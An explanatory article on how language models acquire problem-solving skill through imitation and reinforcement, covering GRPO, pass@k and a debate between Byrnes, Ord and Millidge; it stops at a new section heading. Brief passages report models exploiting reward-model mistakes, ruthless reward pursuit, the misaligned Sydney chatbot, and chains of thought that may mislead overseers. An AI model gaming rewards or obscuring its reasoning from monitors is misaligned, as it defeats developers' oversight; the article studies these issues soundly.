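# Imitation, reinforcement and generalisation: how language models learn to solve problems

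## How language models are trained to solve problems

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers teach such models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic in two ways. They train the model to predict solutions written by people or other models (imitation), and they reward it for successful attempts of its own (reinforcement). Researchers disagree about whether models get their problem-solving methods from imitation or reinforcement, and about whether models can combine those methods to solve problems unlike any in their training data.

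### Learning from given text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next:

loss = − Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

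The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then shifts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total. Every token is a target, so a document of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand corrections. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a botched proof copied from a forum is as good a target as a sound one. But the training text also includes worked solutions, and a model that predicts their next lines well has learned something about how such solutions proceed. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model.

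*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the fullest public records of the later stages of training. It documents every stage in the making of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training followed on 100 billion tokens, with the same loss and only the data changed. The team chose mathematics, code, questions with answers, and "thinking traces", which are long step-by-step solutions. They generated some of these traces with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a trial run on 5 billion tokens, adding such synthetic reasoning data to ordinary web text raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 18.4 to 26.8, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 7.9 to 19.5. So what is now called a base model may already have been trained to imitate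 many worked solutions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the data further, to pairs of a problem and a written-out solution. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give its loss, which is the pretraining loss with the problem held fixed as context:

loss = − Σ log p(solution token t | problem, solution tokens before t)

For reasoning models, a solution consists of a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates before its answer, followed by the answer. People rarely write such solutions in the millions, so developers mostly train on solutions generated by another model, which is called distillation. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on about 2.25 million SFT examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated most of the mathematics and much of the code, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese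 company DeepSeek, generated solutions for chat and other material. For one large set of coding problems, the team collected up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those that passed automatic tests.

Imitation eventually stopped helping. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo further on traces from the strong model Qwen 3 32B, it got worse. They then paired each strong trace with a poor one from a model about fifty times smaller and trained Olmo to prefer the strong one, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This improved the model. DPO doesn't fit neatly into either imitation or reinforcement learning, since other models write all the text but the training signal is a comparison.

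### Learning from scored attempts

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for the final step of its open training recipe. The developer supplies problems whose results a program can check, without worked solutions. The model generates several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and the program scores them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the program compares final answers in mathematics with the known ones and runs the model's code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight goes to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that, during long training, the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

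Such a check does not assess the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right number through two cancelling errors receives the same reward as a clean derivation. The signal is also sparse. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the reward as zero at every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole text. Olmo's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement. A text of that length would provide 14,628 targets as an SFT example, but as a rollout it receives a single score that does not identify which steps earned it.

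The table lists the stages for the 32-billion-parameter model, except for a short stage for handling long documents. The scores are for AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, and come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Stage | Who wrote the text | Signal | Amount | AIME 2025 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | Target for every token | 5.5 trillion tokens | – |
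| Mid-training | People and other models | Target for every token | 100 billion tokens | – |
| SFT | Mostly other models | Target for every token | 2.25 million examples | 66.2 |
| DPO | Other models | Preference between two texts | 200,000 pairs | 70.7 |
| RLVR | The model itself | One score per rollout | 105,000 problems | 72.5, then 78.1 with longer training |

### One step of GRPO

The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward the model should expect, so that training can respond to results better or worse than expected. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

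advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, at a problem, and two are correct. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of rollouts when calculating the standard deviation, which here gives the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for a correct rollout and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes all the tokens in the two correct rollouts more probable, including any detours and mistakes, and all the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable, including any sound steps. Over many problems, mistakes should appear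 more often in wrong rollouts than in correct ones, so on average the updates should make them less probable.

The size of the push depends on one more quantity, the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the model now and its probability when the model generated the rollout. For each token with advantage A, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

averaged over the tokens of a rollout and over the group, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With ε at 0.2, say, a token in a correct rollout stops gaining once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token in a wrong one stops losing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The clipping matters when developers take several updates from one batch of rollouts. The penalty looks like a leash to the starting model, but in practice it is often slack. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest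 version every 400 steps, and Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out.

At the first update after sampling, ρ is 1, so the gradient for a token is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. SFT uses the same log-probability gradient with a weight of one. Apart from length averaging, clipping and the penalty, the two methods therefore differ in who wrote the text and in whether the gradient is weighted by a score, which is negative for failures.

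If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups and drew new problems to fill the batch. For the smaller model, they also removed in advance any problem it already solved in more than five of eight trials.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to lopsided groups, in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half succeed. Olmo's version drops the division for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping it also puts less weight on rare successes at hard problems, which are arguably among the most useful things a model can learn from.

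### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, the model that chooses the next token is called the policy. Text is on-policy if the model in training generated it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. RLVR uses text that is on-policy or nearly so. In large systems, the rollouts often come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, and the ratio ρ corrects for part of the difference. SFT mostly uses off-policy text.

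Off-policy text can contain steps that the model would almost never produce by itself, and training on that text can make them probable. RLVR can reinforce such a step only after it appears in a rollout. However, off-policy training uses another writer's text, while the model must later continue from its own, including its mistakes. Yu and colleagues also report that training on traces that differ from what the model usually produces can damage abilities it already had. They describe methods that replace expert solutions with the model's own correct ones, or with its rewrites of solutions it had got wrong.

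Methods such as rejection sampling separate the loss from the source of the training text, two things that people often conflate. In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem many times, a program discards the failed attempts, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The loss is the same as in imitation, but the model wrote the text itself and a check on results selected it. Whether to call this imitation or reinforcement is partly a matter of taste, and experiments that compare "SFT" with "RL" can differ in either the loss or the source of the text.

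### Counting attempts with pass@k

Because RLVR depends on what a model sometimes manages, researchers need a measure of success over many attempts. The usual one is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

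pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. The average over problems is an unbiased estimate. With 200 attempts of which 4 are correct, pass@100 comes to 0.939. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.867 and is too low on average. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same problem, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

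A model that rarely solves a problem can still be almost certain to solve it at least once if it makes enough attempts. If it succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or 0.994. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 programming tasks with one attempt each, and a variant of the procedure with 100 attempts per task solved 70.2%. For a smaller Codex model, the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are, rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for 100.

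The ranking of two models can also reverse as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With a single attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% of them on average and the second 13%. With twenty attempts, the second solves 84% and the first 67%, because the second has a fair chance at all three problems while the first has almost no chance at one of them. Researchers disagree about what such a reversal shows when the two models are a base model and the same model after RLVR.

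The measure also gives the share of GRPO groups that contain a success to learn from. At a success rate of 2%, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, and the other 85% provide no training signal. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 attempts per problem, which would raise the share with a success to 73%. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, almost no group of either size will contain a success.

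### Four grades of novelty

Claims that a model "generalises" can mean very different things. Suppose a model is trained on pairs of linear equations in two unknowns and, separately, on problems about counting arrangements. The mildest form of generalisation is solving new instances of a known type, such as the same equations with other coefficients. A harder form is solving longer instances, such as systems with six unknowns, which need the same procedure over more steps. Harder still is combining known skills in a new way, as in a problem where the model must count arrangements to obtain the coefficients and then solve the equations. The most extreme form is solving a task that needs a skill absent from training, such as proof by induction when the training data contained no such proofs.

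A model may fail on longer problems even if it has learned the right method. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will solve about 90% of ten-step problems but only about 37% of hundred-step ones. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore greatly improve results on long problems without teaching the model a new procedure. New combinations of skills are a stricter test, though the result depends on what the experimenter counts as one skill. Researchers usually build artificial tasks from operations they treat as indivisible, called atomic skills, so that they know which combinations were left out of training.

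Because models are trained on trillions of tokens, it takes work to establish even the weakest form of generalisation, which is solving questions that were not in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training sources for test questions and found whole validation and test sets. Removing the matches lowered scores on some benchmarks and made no difference on others. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, training on the cleaned data gave a higher score, so a leak does not always inflate results. Outsiders cannot run this search for most models because the developers do not publish the training data. To claim that a skill never occurred in training, researchers need a fully open model or a small one trained from scratch on artificial data.

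### Why the two kinds of learning are hard to separate

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes today's standard recipe as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In practice, imitation and reinforcement are often mixed across these stages, as in DeepSeek's models. The company first made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model without any SFT. R1-Zero solved problems well but wrote badly and mixed languages. For R1, the developers therefore began with SFT on a few thousand readable solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, these included R1-Zero output that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. After a round of reinforcement learning, the resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of SFT, which was followed by a second round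 of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the pipeline as alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning.

R1 could thus learn by imitation a method that first became reliable in R1-Zero through reward. Other models could learn it from R1 in turn, since DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's solutions, and other developers, including the Olmo team, used R1 as a source of training data. The smaller models learn the method by next-token prediction alone, although reinforcement produced it in an earlier model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this arrangement in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They train a base model with GRPO, collect 14,512 correct solutions from the trained model, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them.

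Starting reinforcement learning from a base model does not rule out the influence of earlier worked solutions either. R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but its base model may already have learned from worked solutions in its pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of Olmo 3 with RLVR directly from the base model so that researchers could study this influence with access to the training data, and they removed overlaps between the reinforcement problems and the earlier training text. But Olmo's base model had already been mid-trained on traces from o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

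Scores by stage are a poor guide to what each kind of learning contributes. On AIME 2025, the larger Olmo model scored 66.2 after SFT and 72.5 after RLVR. But the SFT stage copied models that owed part of their skill to reinforcement, so the first score reflects reinforcement as well as imitation. The RLVR score also depended on when the team stopped training. When it extended the reinforcement run from 750 steps to 2,300, the score rose to 78.1, and performance was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

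## The view that imitation supplies the methods

Scores after each training stage don't settle how much imitation and reinforcement each contribute, so people who take a side rely on other evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in detail in July 2026 that language models get most of their abilities from predicting given text, and that RLVR mainly makes them better at judging when to use a method they already know.

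The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to language models. Pretraining on internet text is the bulk of the cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is part of the cherry, though reinforcement learning may take up a larger share of the computing for agents.

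### What Byrnes claims

A model halfway through a long proof can continue, go back to an earlier step, re-examine an assumption or switch strategies. Byrnes thinks the model has learned all these moves from text but lacks a refined sense of which one to make in which situation. That sense differs from field to field, and he thinks models can't learn it well by imitation. On his account, RLVR supplies it, which makes a huge difference in practice because a long solution contains many such choices. Byrnes takes this picture from an interpretability study of open models and treats it as a good default, not as an established fact.

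He calls it absurd to say that RLVR is unimportant, since companies pay for it because it works, and he expects them to use more of it. But he thinks imitation matters far more, comparing RLVR to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest. He points out that developers still spend money on new text for imitation, including reasoning written out by experts. He also cites experiments in which base models, given enough attempts, solve many of the problems that RLVR-trained models solve, though he gives these limited weight because they are old by the field's standards and used open models.

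He narrows the claim by how he classifies borderline cases. He counts DPO as closer to imitation. But if one company trains a model with RLVR and another fine-tunes on that model's chains of thought, he counts that fine-tuning as reinforcement. By that rule, much of Olmo's SFT stage is reinforcement. He has in mind a large developer that pretrains on human text, fine-tunes on its own data and runs RLVR in its own environments.

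### Information per token

One of his arguments rests on a calculation by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord asks how much a model could learn, at most, from each token it processes.

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the maximum drops to about 11 bits. Later it learns to use context, which makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. This is the training loss expressed in bits. For example, a token to which the model gave a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits.

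In RLVR, a check that returns only pass or fail gives at most one bit per rollout. It gives a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 0.14 bits at a success rate of 2% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a rollout in the first generation of reasoning models. For long tasks that a model carries out with tools, he guesses a million. Dividing the bits per token in pretraining by the bits per token in RLVR gives the following ratios.

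| | Rollout of 10,000 tokens | Rollout of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (16 bits per token) | 160,000 | 16 million |
| Later pretraining (3 bits per token) | 30,000 | 3 million |

Ord's summary gives a lower range, from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The totals for a whole model differ just as widely. At 3 bits per token, the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo's pretraining provided up to 16.5 trillion bits. Its RLVR stage used 105,000 problems, and even a hundred rollouts for each would have provided at most 10.5 million bits, so the maximum for pretraining is about 1.6 million times larger.

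Models could fail to absorb the information pretraining offers, so Ord checks his figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumes about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and about 10¹³ training tokens. That makes 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate of the information each token offers. The match surprised him, and he suspects that inefficiencies in learning and in storage happen to cancel. The parameters may also hold much less than they could. But a model would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens for pretraining to fall to the level of RLVR on the longest tasks.

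Ord concedes that his argument may be much weaker than it first seems. His figures are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. A developer can also give partial credit, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle convey 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Even if it used all 32, later pretraining would still offer about 940 times as much information per token as rollouts of 10,000 tokens. The bits also differ in value, since information about success at a task is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

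Byrnes uses the calculation to estimate that if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that it would also account for 0.01% of the change in the weights, unless the learning rates differ drastically. One critic replied that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the way GRPO works supports this objection. A rollout of 10,000 tokens contributes 10,000 gradients, all scaled by a single score. Together they can change the weights a lot while conveying one bit about the world outside the model.

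### Whether the bits are worth the same

Byrnes originally wrote that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement should contribute orders of magnitude less to a model's capabilities than an hour spent on imitation. After a reader asked why developers would then spend so much on reinforcement, he changed the sentence to say that reinforcement conveys orders of magnitude less information. The change was right, because the calculation doesn't show how bits of information translate into capabilities.

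Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, took up that connection two days after Byrnes published. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten. This speed is surprising if reinforcement learning gets so little information. Millidge's explanation is that the few bits RLVR gets all concern the task, because the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. The next-token loss also covers the choice of synonyms, the layout and everything else in the text, so most of what it teaches is noise for someone who only wants the problem solved.

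As evidence, Millidge compares RLVR with repeated SFT on a model's own successful attempts. By a simple count of bits, SFT should win easily, but he reports that it does worse. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only outside information in either method is whether an attempt passed the check. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which alone might explain the gap. *RL in Name Only?*, by contrast, argues that the usual formulation of language-model training as a reinforcement learning problem is degenerate and doesn't quite need the machinery of reinforcement learning. If so, SFT on filtered attempts should come close to RLVR, and the size of the gap Millidge describes needs to be measured.

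Millidge ends up closer to Byrnes's view than he starts. He accepts the count of bits and concludes that reinforcement works only when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the base model already does, so it couldn't teach a model English from scratch. He thinks mid-training has become so important because it brings the base model close enough for some rollouts to succeed. He also thinks the gains from RLVR stay mostly within the kinds of task that earned the reward. But he disputes that a small amount of information must have a small effect.

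Another critic of Byrnes went further, arguing that most of what a model absorbs in pretraining consists of facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A general way of reasoning may take very little space by comparison, since a programmer can write a complete reinforcement learning algorithm in about 500 lines of Python. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is 160,000 bits before compression. Eight rollouts for each of Olmo's 105,000 problems would provide up to 840,000 bits. Real training provides far less than this maximum, and nobody thinks that RLVR writes a program into a model bit by bit. Still, the comparison shows that the shortage of information rules out reinforcement as the source of a large body of knowledge, but not, by itself, as a source of methods.

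Byrnes cites a guess that RLVR takes about 20% of training compute at the leading companies, and allows that the true share could be above half. A sensible company would shift its spending until the last dollar brought the same gain everywhere, so the split suggests that RLVR and imitation are about equally valuable at the margin. That doesn't show how much each contributes in total, because pretraining has steeply diminishing returns, as one participant in the discussion pointed out. If the reducible part of the loss falls with compute to the power of −0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. A company that has already spent heavily on pretraining may well find RLVR the better use of its next dollar, even if most of what the model can do comes from pretraining. Byrnes answers that companies would gladly get the same improvement by imitation, and do so whenever they can distil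 another model that already has the skill, but at the frontier there is no such model.

### Bits of selection

Byrnes also measures each stage by how much it raises the chance of success, counting each doubling of the probability as one bit of selection. In his invented example, imitation raises a model's probability of accomplishing some task from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it to 90%.

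imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 97 × log₂ 10 ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) = log₂ 900 ≈ 10 bits

Imitation therefore gets 97% of the credit. The figure of 10 bits depends on the base model's 0.1%, which Byrnes takes from the experiments with many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a similar result. It argues that RLVR can't sample a solution to which the base model gives zero probability, so it mostly reweights solutions the base model can already produce. But a language model gives almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, so in practice RLVR is limited to solutions common enough to turn up in a rollout.

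The result depends less on the 0.1% figure than one might expect. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 10⁻²⁰, too low for any practical number of attempts to reveal. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Reinforcement has then supplied 65 bits, but imitation has still supplied 266, or 80% of the total. Byrnes considers cases of this kind and adds that a longer answer also lowers the chance of success for random text, far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which raises imitation's share again.

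The result therefore depends on the assumed starting point. An untrained network produces gibberish, and most of the 322 bits go on spelling, grammar and staying on the subject, which everyone agrees come from imitation. To find out where the methods come from, one would start with a model that writes fluent, relevant text but has no method for the problem. If such a model succeeded by luck once in a million attempts, imitation would supply 10 bits by raising the success rate to 0.1%, and reinforcement would supply another 10 by raising it to 90%. Byrnes doesn't estimate how often such a model would succeed, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.

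The logarithm also makes reliability look cheap. Going from 90% to 99.9% cuts failures a hundredfold and counts as 0.15 bits.

### Tracing solutions to pretraining documents

Counting bits says nothing about what the bits contain. A model might pick up answers from its training text, or bits of phrasing, and no usable method at all. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind particular solutions. They used influence functions, which estimate how the log-probability of a given answer would change if training had put slightly more weight on a given document. Apart from the sign, the estimate is

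influence ≈ (gradient for the answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the document)

where each gradient is that of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which the researchers have to approximate. A document scores high if learning from it would also have made the answer more probable.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematics covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

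For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in a random part of the sample, so the answers weren't simply missing, but those documents had no great influence on the solutions. Documents showing how to do the calculation did rank high. Those that gave the slope formula or implemented it in code reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, while the factual questions mostly showed no such pattern. Code was strongly overrepresented among the influential documents for mathematics.

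This looks like a model that learned a procedure from text and applies it to new numbers. For the larger model, however, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence in mathematics than in factual recall, but one would expect the opposite if the model had learned a method from many sources. Ruis and colleagues think this may be noise. They also searched only a sample of the pretraining text, so the models could in theory depend on rare documents outside it, though they give good reasons for doubting this. The bigger limitation is that the mathematics was easy. Both models solved at least 80% of such problems, and learning the slope formula from a textbook is very different from learning how to search for a proof.

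There is also some doubt about influence functions themselves. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them by retraining. They trained small models with and without all the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the influence scores were high for the sentences that had made the difference. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. The paper lists the Cohere study by Ruis and colleagues among those that never verified the method on pretraining data. That study had verified it on fine-tuning data, where removing the influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Neither check used procedures learned in pretraining. The slope documents are convincing partly because a reader can see what they teach without relying on the exact scores.

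Counting is a cruder way to trace behaviour to text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) takes strings from the training data of an open family of models and compares each model's prediction with the tokens that followed the string in that data. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of a sample spread over common and rare, short and long strings. For the rest they differed, sometimes by a lot. Counting gives no prediction for a string that never occurred in training, so it can't explain how a model handles a new problem, and it doesn't isolate procedures. But the results show that "predicting the training text" is a poor description of what a trained model does, even on its own training text.

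### Learning a procedure from its code

An experiment that controls the training text gives stronger evidence. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure after seeing only its source code. They generated Python functions that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave them made-up names. The models had never seen these functions and initially scored zero on them.

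In the version that worked best, fine-tuning had two stages. The model was first trained on the code of 100 functions, along with worked examples of what they return for given inputs. It was then trained on the code of another 100 functions, with no examples. When tested on running the functions in this second group without the code in the prompt, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the correct result 37% of the time. Either stage on its own led to little or no success. For each new function, one piece of code worked about as well as up to 100 worked examples, not counting the first stage. The models could also, to a limited extent, run two functions in sequence after learning them separately.

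So next-token training can teach a model a procedure that the text only describes. But training on the code had almost no effect until the model had learned from other functions how code relates to behaviour, and this condition matters for Byrnes's case. Models may learn that relation from ordinary pretraining text, which contains plenty of code alongside examples of its use, but the experiment doesn't test this. And 37% is well below what the same model achieves with the code in its prompt.

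Cook and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the model first read the code of all the functions and then practised running only some of them. This practice made it better at running the others, whose code it had read but never used. Reinforcement learning worked better here than SFT, which at first led the model to memorise the examples. This fits the view that imitation stores a method and reinforcement makes it usable, though reinforcement here does more than teach the model when to use a skill it already has.

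*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the same conclusion at other scales. It started pretraining with abstract data generated by simple algorithms and formal languages, which has structure but contains no knowledge of the world. A share of 0.1% to 0.3% was enough to help models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual data for web text, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The models therefore probably learned a general skill from the abstract data that carried over to ordinary text. However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model solves more problems.

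The stage at which a model sees worked reasoning seems to matter too. Akter and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) that including it in pretraining brings benefits that a developer can't fully recover by saving the same material for later stages. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), traces from a stronger model used in SFT teach not only answers but also ways of breaking up a problem, expressing uncertainty, using tools and deciding when to stop. Deciding when to stop is a judgement about timing, which Byrnes says models don't learn well by imitation, so its inclusion is a difficulty for his view. The primer also reports that very small sets of demonstrations work only if the skill is already within the base model's reach, which fits his view better.

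### The argument from readable reasoning

Byrnes finds further evidence in models' chains of thought. A model that imitates human text will write readable ones. RLVR usually checks only the result, so nothing keeps the intermediate text readable, and he expects it to drift towards whatever works best. If reinforcement had reshaped models from the ground up, he argues, their reasoning would look like a jumble of tokens from a dozen languages. Their reasoning has become odd in places, but people can still mostly read it, so he concludes that RLVR hasn't changed models very much.

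DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which gives some support to the drift he describes. But DeepSeek then trained R1 to be readable, so the readability of a finished model's reasoning partly reflects the developer's decision and isn't a clean measure of how much reinforcement has done. It also isn't obvious that reinforcement moves reasoning away from readable language. RLVR strengthens text that the model already produces, and that text starts out readable. If ordinary language is a good medium for working through problems, as one reader of Byrnes suggested, a model could learn a great deal from rewards and still reason in ordinary language.

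A more basic objection is that a model can write familiar words while doing something new. Much of its computation happens between tokens, and the text records only the results. Readable text can therefore still be compressed, incomplete or misleading about what produced the answer. Similarly, a mathematician with a new insight may be rearranging well-known ideas, and can write most of it down in familiar terms.

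Byrnes accepts that models may have some new internal strategies, but denies that RLVR could have transformed them completely while leaving their reasoning readable. He compares such a transformation to that of a teenager who takes a first course in number theory and becomes a research mathematician years later. Her teenage self couldn't follow her later notes, even the parts in plain words. RLVR doesn't change a base model that drastically. The argument is persuasive against the idea that reinforcement has completely rebuilt models, but it has little force against the more modest idea that reinforcement adds a handful of new procedures, each of which could be described in ordinary language.

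### Three debates that depend on the answer

Byrnes cares about the question partly because people hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that chains of thought are readable because models get most of their abilities from imitation, and that this won't change soon unless training methods do. Byrnes argues in the other direction, treating readable reasoning as evidence that imitation is important. Both inferences are reasonable, but using each to support the other would be circular without independent evidence. Reasoning could also become unreadable whichever view of imitation is right. Pretraining is cheapest with networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel, and such networks have to write out long reasoning as text. One critic noted that as reinforcement takes a larger share of the cost of training,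 developers have less reason to keep that design. Byrnes called this plausible.

The second debate is about how far the abilities of language models will reach. Models should do well where people have left data and concepts to learn from if those abilities come from imitation, and where a program can check the result if they come from RLVR. Byrnes thinks both matter and notes that models are strongest where they have both, as in debugging software. He is unconvinced that automatic checks alone will let language models master a field far from anything people have thought about, and he knew of no demonstration when he wrote. He sees nothing in RLVR so far comparable to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human games. He thinks recent mathematical results by AI systems fit this view, because mathematicians who know the background can follow them with concepts they already have. Ord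 has a related worry about breadth, since pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had aimed at, while he expects RLVR to bring large gains in the areas where companies apply it and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

The third is alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Byrnes believes that abilities built by reinforcement tend to come with a ruthless pursuit of the reward, while imitation produces something closer to the range of human behaviour. That range includes plenty of bad behaviour. His example is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no reinforcement learning at all and was badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way. He thinks RLVR gradually dilutes whatever decency a model took from human text, though he doesn't claim to know how fast.

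Byrnes's critics are not much reassured by the idea that imitation accounts for a large share of what a model learns. They argue that a model's goals, like a method of reasoning, may take up very few bits, so a short period of reinforcement could change them while leaving nearly everything else in place. Byrnes replies that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has already learned something like pursuing an aim, and it can act on such plans once it can use tools. But he shares part of the critics' worry. If a comparatively small amount of RLVR is already enough to cause the ruthless behaviour that developers now report, he expects more such behaviour as they scale RLVR up.

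## The view that reinforcement creates new methods

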